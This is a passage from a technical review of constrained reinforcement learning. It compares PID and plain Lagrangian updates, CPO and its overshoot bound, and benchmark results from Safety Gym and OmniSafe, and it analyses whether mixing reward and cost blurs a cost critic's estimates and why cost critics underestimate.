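Here ξ is the latest excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot go below 0. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or 0 if cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set how strongly λ responds to each.

The proportional term applies a large penalty as soon as cost is far over budget and reduces it as the excess shrinks. Cost should then come down sooner, which leaves less excess to accumulate in the running sum I. The derivative term can raise λ before the policy goes over budget. If cost climbs from 10 to 20 with a budget of 25, and I is 0, the plain update leaves λ at 0. With equal proportional and derivative gains K, the PID rule sets λ to −5K + 10K = 5K.

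Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time and less sensitivity to settings, but someone still has to choose the gains. Ji and colleagues warn that λ oscillates if K_P is too large and updates slowly if K_P is too small, and that a large K_D makes λ respond too strongly to noise in the measured costs. They describe a similar trade-off for the learning rate in the plain update.

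The 2022 paper *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* found that oscillations in λ visibly disturbed the learning curves. The effect was strongest in feasible actor-critic, which uses a neural network to set a different λ for each state.

Slow updates to λ can also let cost spike when the agent learns a new skill. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CPO, compared it with a Lagrangian baseline on a task where a four-legged "ant" earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. The baseline roughly met its constraint until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then spiked because running required a higher λ and the update could not raise it quickly enough. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting λ at 1,000 in two simpler tasks with a point-like robot.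 This kept the policy within the cost limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

### How sensitive the result is to λ and the budget

Spoor and colleagues tested how much the choice of λ matters by training Lagrangian PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks: four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks. For each task, they trained ten agents for 35 million steps at each of 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. They rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost had equal influence at λ = 1, which should make values of λ comparable across tasks.

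The λ that they selected for a given budget still varied several-fold among the navigation tasks:

| Task (Point robot, level 1) | λ for a budget of 25 | λ for a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 |

Even these values did not reliably produce the intended cost. On Circle, λ = 0.80 gave an average cost of 4.75, where the target was 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing they applied when estimating the relation between λ and cost. On Button, λ = 4.33 gave a cost of 14.11. These results support the argument for setting a cost limit and letting the algorithm find λ, since a sweep of 250 training runs per task did not always identify the right value.

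They then compared the plain λ update with a PID version at two budgets per task. Judged by mean cost over the last 5% of training, the plain update stayed within budget in 12 of the 16 cases and the PID version in 9, though several of the others were over by less than 2. Neither was consistently better, and which one did better could change with the budget. On Button with a budget of 10, the plain update had a mean cost of 7.78 and the PID version 15.56. With a budget of 25, the plain update went slightly over (26.73) and the PID version did not (24.85).

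This is a weak test of PID control because Spoor and colleagues used only one set of gains, with K_D set to 0. Without the derivative term, the controller cannot respond to rising cost as described above.

On Circle, tightening the cost budget below about 20 sharply reduces the agent's reward, while loosening it above 20 adds little. On Button, reward rises almost linearly with the budget. A budget of 25 can therefore be strict in one task and lenient in another, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at two or more budgets chosen for each task, such as 15 and 40 for Goal. They also point out that, because results varied widely between training runs, a method with a good average can still produce individual agents that violate the constraint.

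### Constrained policy optimization

Lagrangian PPO detects that a policy exceeds the cost limit only after running it. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, which requires estimating a policy's cost before the agent uses it.

They start from a known identity that relates the costs of two policies. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)]

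where A_c is the old policy's cost advantage, and the average runs over the states that π′ visits (with nearer states counting for more) and the actions that π′ takes there. The total change in cost is the sum of how much costlier each new action is than the old policy's average.

The careful and careless policies beside the corridor's hazard show why this works. Their expected costs are 0.01 and 0.9. Under the careful policy, the cost advantage is 0.99 for going ahead and −0.01 for stepping around. Averaging these over the careless policy's actions gives 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.89, which is the difference between the two expected costs. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is not needed because there is only one decision.

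In a longer task, the algorithm does not know which states the new policy will visit. CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited, which are already in the recorded data. The constraint on the new policy π becomes

J_c(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)] ≤ d

with states from the current policy π_k and actions from π. This is the surrogate constraint. The algorithm estimates the first term from recorded episodes and builds the second from cost advantages, which it estimates with the cost critic.

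The substitution is accurate for small policy changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. If the new policy takes a different turn at the start of the arena, it may reach hazards that the old policy never came near. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies differ more. The average divergence over visited states must be at most δ, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01.

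Within the trust region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest average reward advantage that satisfies the surrogate constraint. A neural network has too many parameters to solve this exactly, so the algorithm approximates it. It treats reward and cost as linear in the change to the parameters, Δθ, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximise g·Δθ subject to (J_c(π_k) − d) + b·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

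Here g is the gradient of reward and b the gradient of cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. The solution has the form

Δθ = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

The number μ sets the length of the step, and ν is the weight on cost. So ν is a Lagrange multiplier, like λ in Lagrangian PPO, but CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, whereas Lagrangian PPO carries λ over from one update to the next. Because the solution is approximate, CPO shortens the step if necessary until it satisfies both the original surrogate constraint and the trust-region constraint on the recorded data.

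Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no step inside the trust region would bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

This goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest, and ignores reward.

CPO depends more on the cost critic than Lagrangian PPO does. Its surrogate constraint multiplies the average cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If the critic understates the cost of the actions that the policy is moving towards by an average of 0.03, the new policy's cost will be 3 higher than predicted. The scale of the advantages also matters, because CPO has no slowly adjusting λ to compensate for errors in it. If the estimated advantages are twice their true size, the predicted cost reduction will be twice the actual one, and the update may leave the policy over budget.

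Achiam and colleagues had a related problem with the weight w in generalised advantage estimation. For the ant and a simulated humanoid, setting w = 1 greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 for these robots, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

### What the worst-case bound permits

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far a CPO update can overshoot the budget:

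J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)²

The new symbol ε_c is the largest expected cost advantage that the new policy has in any state, ignoring its sign. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

The bound therefore allows a discounted cost of 165 against a budget of 25. But if the cost at each step is 0 or 1, discounted cost at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100, even for an agent that is unsafe at every step, so with these numbers the bound rules out no policy.

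The excess is large mainly because of the factor (1 − γ)². Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the excess to about 563 when the largest possible discounted cost is 200. Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess slowly, because the excess scales with the square root of δ. Reducing it from 140 to 1 with the other numbers unchanged would require a δ nearly 20,000 times smaller, and training would take correspondingly small steps. Achiam and colleagues also described a stricter update that is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but rejected it for practical use because its steps might be too small.

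The proof also assumes exact cost advantages and an exact solution to the update, so it does not cover errors in the critic, the sampled data or the linear approximation. The bound explains why a trust region limits the damage from a bad update, but only experiments can show whether CPO stays near its budget.

### The learned failure predictor

Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues built in a safety margin. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps, 5 for the point-like robot and 20 for the others. They added this probability to the ordinary cost of 0 or 1 and had CPO constrain the total. An agent heading towards the edge of the safe area therefore began to incur cost before crossing it.

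They compared CPO with and without the predictor, measuring the ordinary cost in both cases. The predictor almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors, though even without it CPO's cost was close to the limit. They left the predictor out of one task, in which episodes lasted only 15 steps.

A person watching the agent can interpret the predictor's output more easily than a cost critic's, because it is a probability over a stated number of steps. However, Achiam and colleagues used the predictor only to shape training, and their comparison measures its effect on the policy's cost, not how often its warnings were correct.

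Overall, in the CPO paper's experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit and generally enforced the constraint better than the Lagrangian baseline, without giving up reward. In most tasks, the cost plotted for this comparison included the amount added by the predictor, because CPO constrained that total.

### Safety Gym's comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. They trained five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, using three random seeds for each, a cost budget of 25 and 10 million training steps (100 million for Doggo). Two of the algorithms ignored cost: PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits policy changes with a trust region. The other three were CPO, which is a constrained form of TRPO, and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

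They divided every score by unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment, then averaged the results. Violation is the amount by which average episode cost exceeds the budget. If unconstrained PPO is 100 over budget, a normalized violation of 0.5 means the algorithm is 50 over. The cost rate covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
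| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept most of the reward but left well over half of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost and most of the reward. On the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0, so its violation was low there for a robot that had not learned the task. The Point environments are more informative because that robot is easy to control. There, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.348 and a violation of 0.054, compared with 1.005 and 0.353 for CPO.

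Ray and colleagues conclude that approximation errors keep CPO from fully satisfying constraints in almost all of these environments, and infer that the environments are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. They note that the Lagrangian methods enforced the constraint more or less reliably despite their own approximation errors, and that this contradicts the 2017 result.

The explanation is plausible, but it covers several possible causes that their experiments do not separate. The errors might come from the cost critic, the small number of episodes in each batch, the linear approximation, or the use of the old policy's states in place of the new one's. They also left out the failure predictor, which had nearly offset CPO's errors in 2017, and did not test whether restoring it would close the gap. They tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results do not show the best each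 type of algorithm can do.

Later evidence suggests that critic error alone does not fully explain the difference. Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that the cost critic underestimates true cost in both CPO and PID Lagrangian training. If the critics in both kinds of method are too low, part of the difference probably comes from how the methods respond. When a CPO update removes less cost than predicted, the next update starts from the measured excess and can fall short in the same way. A Lagrangian method raises λ after every batch that is over budget, so the penalty keeps growing until cost comes down. Testing CPO with a highly accurate critic and no other changes would help show how much each factor contributes.

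### Later benchmarks

The 2019 ranking has mostly held up, though the gap looks smaller. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO-type methods earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained ones but were less safe, particularly in complex tasks. The Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated set of benchmark results from the library's developers, covers 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. In the six velocity tasks, CPO's mean cost was within budget every time and PPO-Lagrangian's in all but one. The eight navigation tasks, which use the Point and Car robots, were harder:

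| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over budget | Cost, averaged over the eight | Reward, averaged over the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| PPO with PID | 6 | 30.2 | 2.2 |
| TRPO with PID | 4 | 24.0 | 6.5 |

TRPO-Lagrangian is the closest match to CPO because both build on TRPO, and it earned slightly more reward at a lower cost. But CPO exceeded the cost limit by only about 15 on average, while unconstrained TRPO exceeded it by about 157. CPO's share of TRPO's excess was much smaller than in 2019, although these tasks leave out Doggo and Push. None of the Lagrangian methods was reliable either. PPO-Lagrangian was especially erratic. In one task with the Car robot, its mean cost was 47.86, with a standard deviation of 103.

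The CRAX results from 2026, in which Lagrangian PPO nearly always met its budget but earned little reward, support the same conclusion. Spoor and colleagues did not test CPO, but their results show how much the training setup matters. On the Goal task with the Point robot, their Lagrangian PPO agents earned a reward of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, while OmniSafe's benchmark reports a reward of 13.0 at almost the same cost, 25.8. Both used OmniSafe's code, but Spoor and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as many steps and rescaled the gradients.

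CPO's results on the same task vary even more. OmniSafe reports a reward of 20.5 and a cost of 28.8, slightly over budget, while Tetteh and Fleming's CPO agents stayed within budget but earned a reward of only 2.9. Because results for the same algorithm can differ this much, it is hard to attribute a modest difference between CPO and Lagrangian PPO to how they use the cost critic.

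## Whether Lagrangian mixing blurs the cost signal

Lagrangian PPO combines reward and cost only after separate critics have estimated each of them, so the combination does not directly change what the cost critic learns. Other algorithms combine the two earlier and train a single mixed critic, from which an observer cannot recover the expected cost. Reward and cost can meet in four places:

- In the reward: the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step, and trains one critic on the result.
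- In the advantages: the algorithm trains two critics, and combines their advantages when it updates the policy.
- In shared network layers: the critics share some weights with each other or with the policy, so training one also changes the others.
- In the policy: both critics evaluate a policy that λ has shaped, even if they have no weights in common.

### One critic trained on reward minus cost

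*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, a method that trains a mixed critic. The critic learns the expected discounted sum of penalised rewards r − λc, and the policy update uses its advantages. RCPO still sets λ from measured cost, as Lagrangian PPO does.

Tessler and colleagues designed RCPO to handle constraints that a critic cannot learn directly. Temporal-difference learning needs a quantity that splits into this step's amount plus the discounted value of the next state, and an average over a whole episode does not split that way. RCPO therefore gives the critic discounted cost as a guide and sets λ by measuring the original constraint on complete episodes. The convergence proof assumes that any policy at a local minimum of discounted cost also satisfies the original constraint.

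Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. Final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% and was slightly over the limit for three robots. They compared RCPO with PPO trained at several fixed values of λ. This shows the effect of adapting λ but does not test one critic against two.

### Why the cost cannot be recovered

For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, the mixed value is a simple combination of the two separate values:

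V_mix(s) = E[(r_0 − λc_0) + γ(r_1 − λc_1) + γ²(r_2 − λc_2) + …]

= E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …] − λE[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …]

= V_r(s) − λV_c(s)

The second line only regroups the terms and moves the constant λ outside the average. This requires the same discount factor for reward and cost. The same steps work for action-values, and subtracting the state-value identity from the action-value identity gives A_mix = A_r − λA_c.

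With exact critics, RCPO would therefore compute the same combined advantage as Lagrangian PPO, apart from the division by 1 + λ. The choice between one critic and two affects training only because critics are imperfect and λ changes. Imperfect critics can still satisfy the identity if they store their values in a table. If the identity holds at the start and all three critics use the same data and step size, it continues to hold while λ is fixed, because each temporal-difference update is linear in the reward and the current estimates. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so their estimates can deviate from the identity.

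The identity gives the mixed value from V_r and V_c, but the mixed value alone isn't enough to recover them. Suppose one state has V_r = 10 and V_c = 2, and another has V_r = 14 and V_c = 6. At λ = 1 both have a mixed value of 8, although the second state has three times as much expected future cost.

The Mars rover task that Tessler and colleagues used shows how this could mislead someone. A rover crosses a grid to reach a goal, losing 0.01 of reward per step and λ if it crashes into a rock, which ends the episode. With their starting λ of 0.6 and discount factor γ of 0.99, a safe position 30 steps from the goal has a value of about −0.26. A position right beside the goal with a 43% chance of an immediate crash has about the same value, if the final step's 0.01 is left out, so the mixed critic's value can't be used to tell the two positions apart.

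The cost can be recovered from two mixed critics trained for the same policy at different values of λ. In the first example, both states have a mixed value of 8 at λ = 1, and they have values of 6 and 2 at λ = 2. The differences, 2 and 6, are the expected costs. But training a cost critic is simpler, because this method requires a second network and a policy that stays the same while both critics learn.

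How much a mixed value reveals about cost also depends on λ. At λ = 0, where the RCPO robot experiments started, the critic learns nothing about cost. At λ = 100, the two states above have values of −190 and −586, so the output mostly reflects cost and ranks them correctly. A mixed critic may therefore be a usable danger signal late in a run, if λ has grown large, but useless early in the same run, and an observer would need to know λ to tell which.

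Separate estimates are useful outside constrained problems too. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues split an ordinary reward into its components and train a value estimate for each. They use these estimates to examine why an agent behaves as it does and to improve its design. A separate cost critic offers the same kind of insight into one especially important component, the cost.

### What happens when λ changes

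When λ rises from 1 to 2, the correct mixed values of the two states fall from 8 to 6 and 2. The old critic still gives 8 for both, so it overestimates them by 2 and 6. In general, the error immediately after a change in λ is the size of the change times V_c(s), so it is largest for the states with the most cost ahead. The critic overestimates the values of those states when λ rises, which happens when the agent is over budget, and underestimates them when λ falls.

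Separate critics do not have this problem. The algorithm multiplies the existing cost estimates by the new λ and subtracts the results from the reward estimates, which immediately gives 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 and 14 − 2 × 6 = 2. A mixed critic has to learn these new values from experience.

The critic can take several rounds of training to adjust to a new λ. Suppose the agent incurs cost at a steady rate, the critic was exact before λ changed, and the policy has not yet reacted. With γ = 0.99, the effect of the new λ on the correct value comes from costs spread over hundreds of steps. A training target that uses generalised advantage estimation with w = 0.95 includes only about 17% of that effect, because it relies on the old critic for most of the later steps. Even if the critic fits these targets perfectly, each round removes only about 17% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes four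 rounds.

Tessler and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by assuming that the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all, so the critic has effectively converged before λ moves. In their robot experiments, λ had a far smaller learning rate than either network, which should have kept staleness low, but the critic's learning rate was half the policy's. The same was true in the Mars rover experiments. Learning rates for different networks are not directly comparable, so this does not show that the critic lagged, but it leaves unclear whether the experiments met the proof's assumption.

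ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a reimplementation of RCPO within PPO, departs further from the proof. Its λ has a higher learning rate than the policy, and the policy and critic learn at the same speed. The agent still learned to run within its torque limit on the one task in the post, so RCPO can tolerate some violation of the assumption. But the result is harder to interpret because the formula for updating λ uses the measured cost minus the limit, while the printed code uses the measured cost minus λ itself. If the experiments used that line, λ moved towards the measured cost regardless of the limit.

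### Combining advantages from two critics

In Lagrangian PPO, a rise in λ can turn an action's combined advantage from positive to negative. The cost critic's target is still c + γV_c(s′), which includes neither the reward nor λ.

SafePO's published code records a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each action before combining them. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* documents a version of Lagrangian PPO that takes the two advantages as separate inputs.

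The argument that a separate cost critic stays free of reward has three premises:

1. The cost critic has its own weights.
2. Its training target contains only recorded costs and its own estimates for later states.
3. The policy update does not change the cost critic's weights.

It follows that, for a given policy and a given set of recorded steps, the cost critic learns the same values whatever λ is.

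The first premise fails if the critics share layers. The second fails if a method biases its critics on purpose, as *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does by pushing its reward and cost critics in opposite directions. The third needs care in algorithms that update the policy using the cost critic's gradient with respect to the action. That gradient passes through the critic, so the code has to leave the critic's weights unchanged during the policy update.

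Standard Lagrangian PPO satisfies all three premises. But the conclusion holds only for a given policy and dataset, and λ changes both.

### How λ still affects a separate cost critic

A higher λ can turn a risky policy into a much safer one. In the corridor with a detour, that would lower the correct V_c beside the hazard from 0.9 to 0.01. The new estimate is right for the new policy, so the signal isn't blurred. But an observer who compares readings from different points in training has to remember that they describe different policies.

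*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) includes an ablation that shows how much the policy can change when cost is removed from its update. The algorithm trains agents that choose both a type of action and continuous settings for it. It first uses reward and cost estimates to compute a better distribution over actions, then fits the policy to that distribution. The ablation removes cost from the first step but keeps everything else, including the cost critic. On a parking task with a cost limit of 1, mean cost rose from 1.06 to 51.39, and mean reward fell from 23.26 to −18.30. Across four tasks and three cost limits, the ablation moved eight of the twelve combinations from within the limit to over it.

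The cost critic's training rule was the same with and without the change, but on the parking task the policy it was evaluating had nearly fifty times the cost. The size of the effect varies by task, and on one called Sliding, mean cost at the same limit fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.52. These figures measure the policies' costs and not the critics' accuracy, so they show that the correct estimates changed but not whether the critics' estimates changed to match.

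A change in λ can also make a separate cost critic stale, though less directly than a mixed one, because the critic takes time to catch up with the new policy. After λ rises and the policy becomes more careful, a critic trained on the old policy's behaviour should overestimate cost. After λ falls and the policy takes more risks, the critic should underestimate cost, which is the more dangerous error for a warning signal. PPO limits policy changes, which should keep this lag small in any one update. How large the lag becomes over many updates has to be measured, and it cannot be determined from final rewards and costs.

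λ also affects which experiences the critic learns from. Suppose the agent reaches the cell beside the hazard 30 times in a batch. A policy that enters the hazard 90% of the time will supply plenty of examples of the resulting cost. A policy that enters it 1% of the time has a 74% chance of supplying none. After many such batches, the critic's estimates for what happens inside the hazard rest on old training and on generalisation from other states. An observer would most want a reliable estimate if the agent ended up there by accident, and that is where a successful policy leaves the critic with the least recent data.

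Algorithms that store and reuse old experience have more examples of dangerous behaviour, but λ still influences what they store. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) compares three formulas for combining reward and cost in the policy update, with all other learning settings the same. The standard formula always weights the cost critic's gradient by λ. The second applies that weight only where estimated cost exceeds a threshold, and the third increases the weight as estimated cost rises further above the threshold. Each run learns its own critics from its own stored experience and follows its own sequence of λ values, so changing the formula changes what the cost critic learns from, even though the formula never appears in the critic's target.

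The threshold formulas also depend more on the critic's scale. A constant offset in the estimate does not affect the standard formula, but it could put a dangerous action below the threshold, and the policy update would then ignore that action's cost.

### Shared layers and different scales

If the reward and cost critics share layers, reward can affect the cost estimate directly. Suppose a shared layer outputs one number, u, the reward critic outputs 5u, and the cost critic outputs u. At u = 1, their estimates are 5 and 1. If the true values are 6 and 1, only the reward critic is wrong. Raising u to 1.2 corrects the reward estimate but also raises the cost estimate to 1.2, although the true cost is still 1.

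Real networks have many shared features and separate output weights, so they can usually fit both reward and cost values eventually. During training, however, a large error in the reward estimate can make a good cost estimate worse. This is likely to be more severe if rewards are on a much larger scale than costs, because reward errors then dominate the updates to the shared layers. If the policy also uses those layers, λ affects the cost critic directly too, because the policy update depends on the combined advantage and changes features that the critic relies on.

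*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues) describes the same trade-off between a policy and its value function. Separate networks avoid interference between the two objectives, while a shared network lets each use features that the other has learned. To get both benefits, the method alternates between training the policy and transferring features. Reward and cost critics probably interfere in a similar way, but this is an inference, since the paper is about policies and value functions.

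Ray and colleagues used separate policy and value networks in all their Safety Gym experiments, which prevents policy updates from changing the critics. In the Mars rover experiment, by contrast, the policy and the mixed critic shared three convolutional layers.

Differences in scale can matter even without shared layers, and the effect depends on when the algorithm corrects for them. SafePO has an option to normalise costs before training. If that option divided every cost by 0.2, the critic would output 12.5 for a state with an expected cost of 2.5. The ranking of states would be the same, but an observer would have to multiply the output by 0.2 before comparing it with a budget. If the scaling factor changed during training, as it does when the code estimates it from recent data, outputs from different times would also be in different units.

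Normalising the advantages doesn't change the cost critic, but it changes the meaning of λ. Suppose reward advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and cost advantages a standard deviation of 0.1. At λ = 1, an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.2 has a combined advantage of 0.8, before dividing by 1 + λ. If the algorithm first divides each advantage by its standard deviation, they become 0.5 and 2, and the combined advantage is −1.5. The policy update now discourages an action it would otherwise have encouraged, even though the critic's estimate of that action's cost is the same.

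### Comparisons that come close

A direct test would change only the critics and keep the policy update, the λ rule and the amount of training the same. No such test appears to have been published, though several comparisons resemble one.

Tomilin and colleagues compare subtracting cost from reward with Lagrangian PPO, but the two methods also differ in whether the weight on cost adapts during training. The same problem affects the fixed-weight baselines in the RCPO robot experiments and in the ICLR reimplementation, where every version also trains a mixed critic. On the Mars rover task, Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a Lagrangian method that estimates the objective from sampled episodes. RCPO learned faster and varied less, which suggests that a mixed critic is better than relying on samples alone, but separate reward and cost critics might have done equally well.

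*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) includes a closer match. It adds the cost so far to the state in soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. One version uses a cost critic to rule out actions whose predicted total cost exceeds the limit, and takes the action with the least future cost if none qualifies. The other version adds a penalty to the reward. In a grid world, only the version with the penalty both performed well and met its constraint. In a simulated highway task, the version without the penalty was safe but overly cautious, and the penalty corrected this. These results support putting cost into the reward, but the two versions also choose actions by different rules, so the difference in results may not come from the critics.

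*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two places to add the safety term. Its main method adjusts the reward with the output of a separate safety critic, while one ablation leaves the reward unadjusted and subtracts a weighted cost advantage when it scores candidate actions. This comparison changes the right variable, but both versions have a separate safety critic, so neither shows what an algorithm loses without one. The ablations also show how hard it is to match scales. The advantage-mixing ablation clips the cost advantage to between −3 and 3 to match the reward advantage. The reward-adjusting versions need different weights because the main method's critic outputs a probability, while ordinary cost values can be much larger than 1.

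OpenAI's code for the Safety Gym paper might offer a way to test whether mixing blurs the cost signal. *safety-starter-agents*, SourcePulse's summary of the repository, lists the same five algorithms that Ray and colleagues evaluated. The code has options for a penalised reward and a penalised objective. The names suggest that the first option trains a mixed critic and the second trains separate critics, but they are not enough to confirm this. Ray and colleagues published only one set of PPO-Lagrangian results and did not compare the options.

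Algorithm names can mislead in other libraries too. OmniSafe's benchmark includes an algorithm called RCPO. A library could use that name for an adaptive penalty applied to two separate advantages. Comparing that version with Lagrangian PPO would not test a mixed critic.

### An experiment that would settle it

Two questions need separate experiments: how well each design represents cost for a fixed policy, and how each affects training.

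For the first, a researcher could save about 20 policies from a Lagrangian PPO run, some while λ was rising and some while it was falling. The researcher would collect one dataset from each policy and use it to train a mixed critic at several values of λ, a separate cost critic, and a network with shared layers and two outputs. To get the true values, the researcher would restart the simulator many times from the same states and average the discounted cost that follows. Since the policy and data are fixed, any difference in accuracy must come from the critics. The mixed critic has no cost output to check, but the researcher could test how well its values rank states by true cost.

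If multiplying all rewards by ten increases the shared network's cost errors but not the separate critic's, then learning the rewards interferes with cost prediction through the shared layers.

The second experiment would train agents from scratch with each of the three designs, using the same λ rule, discount factor and number of training steps, and roughly the same number of network weights. Results in Safety-Gymnasium vary enough between runs that ten or more seeds per design would be sensible. Each agent would also have a monitoring critic, a separate network that learns cost from the recorded data but does not influence the policy. This would provide the same kind of cost estimate for all three designs and show how its accuracy varies as λ changes.

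Each agent would produce its own sequence of λ values. To control for this, the researcher could record λ from one run and impose the same sequence on agents of the other designs. If the mixed critic matches the separate critics while λ is steady but falls behind when λ changes quickly, staleness is the likely cause. If it falls behind even at a constant λ, the more likely cause is the difficulty of fitting reward and cost with one network.

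The monitoring critic would also be useful outside the experiment. RCPO already records the cost of every step, so a designer who prefers a mixed critic for training can add a separate cost critic for observers, though this requires one more network.

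## Why cost critics underestimate, and what the corrections do

A cost critic can be inaccurate even when reward is kept out of its training. Researchers who compared cost estimates with measured cost have mostly found the estimates too low, which is more dangerous than too high because a warning based on them can miss unsafe behaviour. The usual explanation is that training steers the agent towards actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate.

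### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimates have independent errors of +2 or −2 with equal probability. The four possible pairs of estimates, (8, 8), (8, 12), (12, 8) and (12, 12), are then equally likely. If an algorithm always picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 in three cases and 12 in the fourth, which averages 9. Neither action's estimate is biased, but the estimate for the chosen action is 1 too low on average.

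In general, for errors that average 0,

E[min_a (Q_C(s, a) + error)] ≤ min_a Q_C(s, a)

The expected minimum is 8.125 with five such actions, and 8 with two actions and errors of ±4. If one of the original two actions had a true cost of 15, the algorithm would always choose the other, and that action's estimate would be right on average. Minimisation bias is therefore worst when the critic is noisy and several actions have similar costs.

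Temporal-difference learning passes the error back to earlier states. In Q-learning, an algorithm that assumes the best action at every later step, the target for a cost estimate is c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′). If the minimum is 1 too low and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.99 too low. If every state along a path has the same kind of tie, the underestimate k steps before the end is B_k = γ(B_{k−1} + 1), with B_0 = 0. That gives 0.99 one step back, 1.97 two steps back and about 9.5 ten steps back. This is an extreme case, because real paths are not made up entirely of ties.

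Actor-critic algorithms usually don't take an explicit minimum in the cost target, but Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the policy update has a similar effect. When λ is above 0, the update moves the policy towards actions with low cost estimates, including actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

Gao and colleagues adapt a related argument from TD3, an algorithm designed to correct overestimated rewards. Consider a small update that reduces cost. With exact costs it would produce a policy π, and with the critic's estimates it produces π̂. If Q̂ is the critic's average estimate for a policy's actions and Q is the true average, the argument amounts to

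Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂)

The first inequality holds because the update chose π̂ to make the estimated costs low, and the last holds because π would make the true costs low. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not overestimate π's cost on average. Together, they imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy that the agent will use. If the critic's estimates start out too high, the argument does not show that they end up too low.

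### Why cost is less forgiving than reward

A reward critic can be badly wrong and still be useful. If two actions are worth 30 and 50 and the critic outputs 3 and 5, the policy update still favours the better action. Wu and colleagues point out that a cost estimate has less room for error when the algorithm compares it with a fixed budget. If the true cost is 26, the estimate is 24 and the budget is 25, the penalty weight λ falls when it should rise. If λ could adjust fully at each step, it would be 0 for any estimate within budget and infinite for any estimate above it, so a small error could remove an unlimited penalty or impose one.

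Lagrangian PPO largely avoids this problem because it sets λ from recorded episode costs. A person reading the critic is still exposed to it, because concluding from an estimate of 24 that the agent is within a budget of 25 relies on the estimate's exact value.

### What the measurements show

Wu and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, which is off-policy because it reuses stored experience from earlier policies. During training on two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. The critic's estimates were far too low, and the agents often exceeded their cost budgets.

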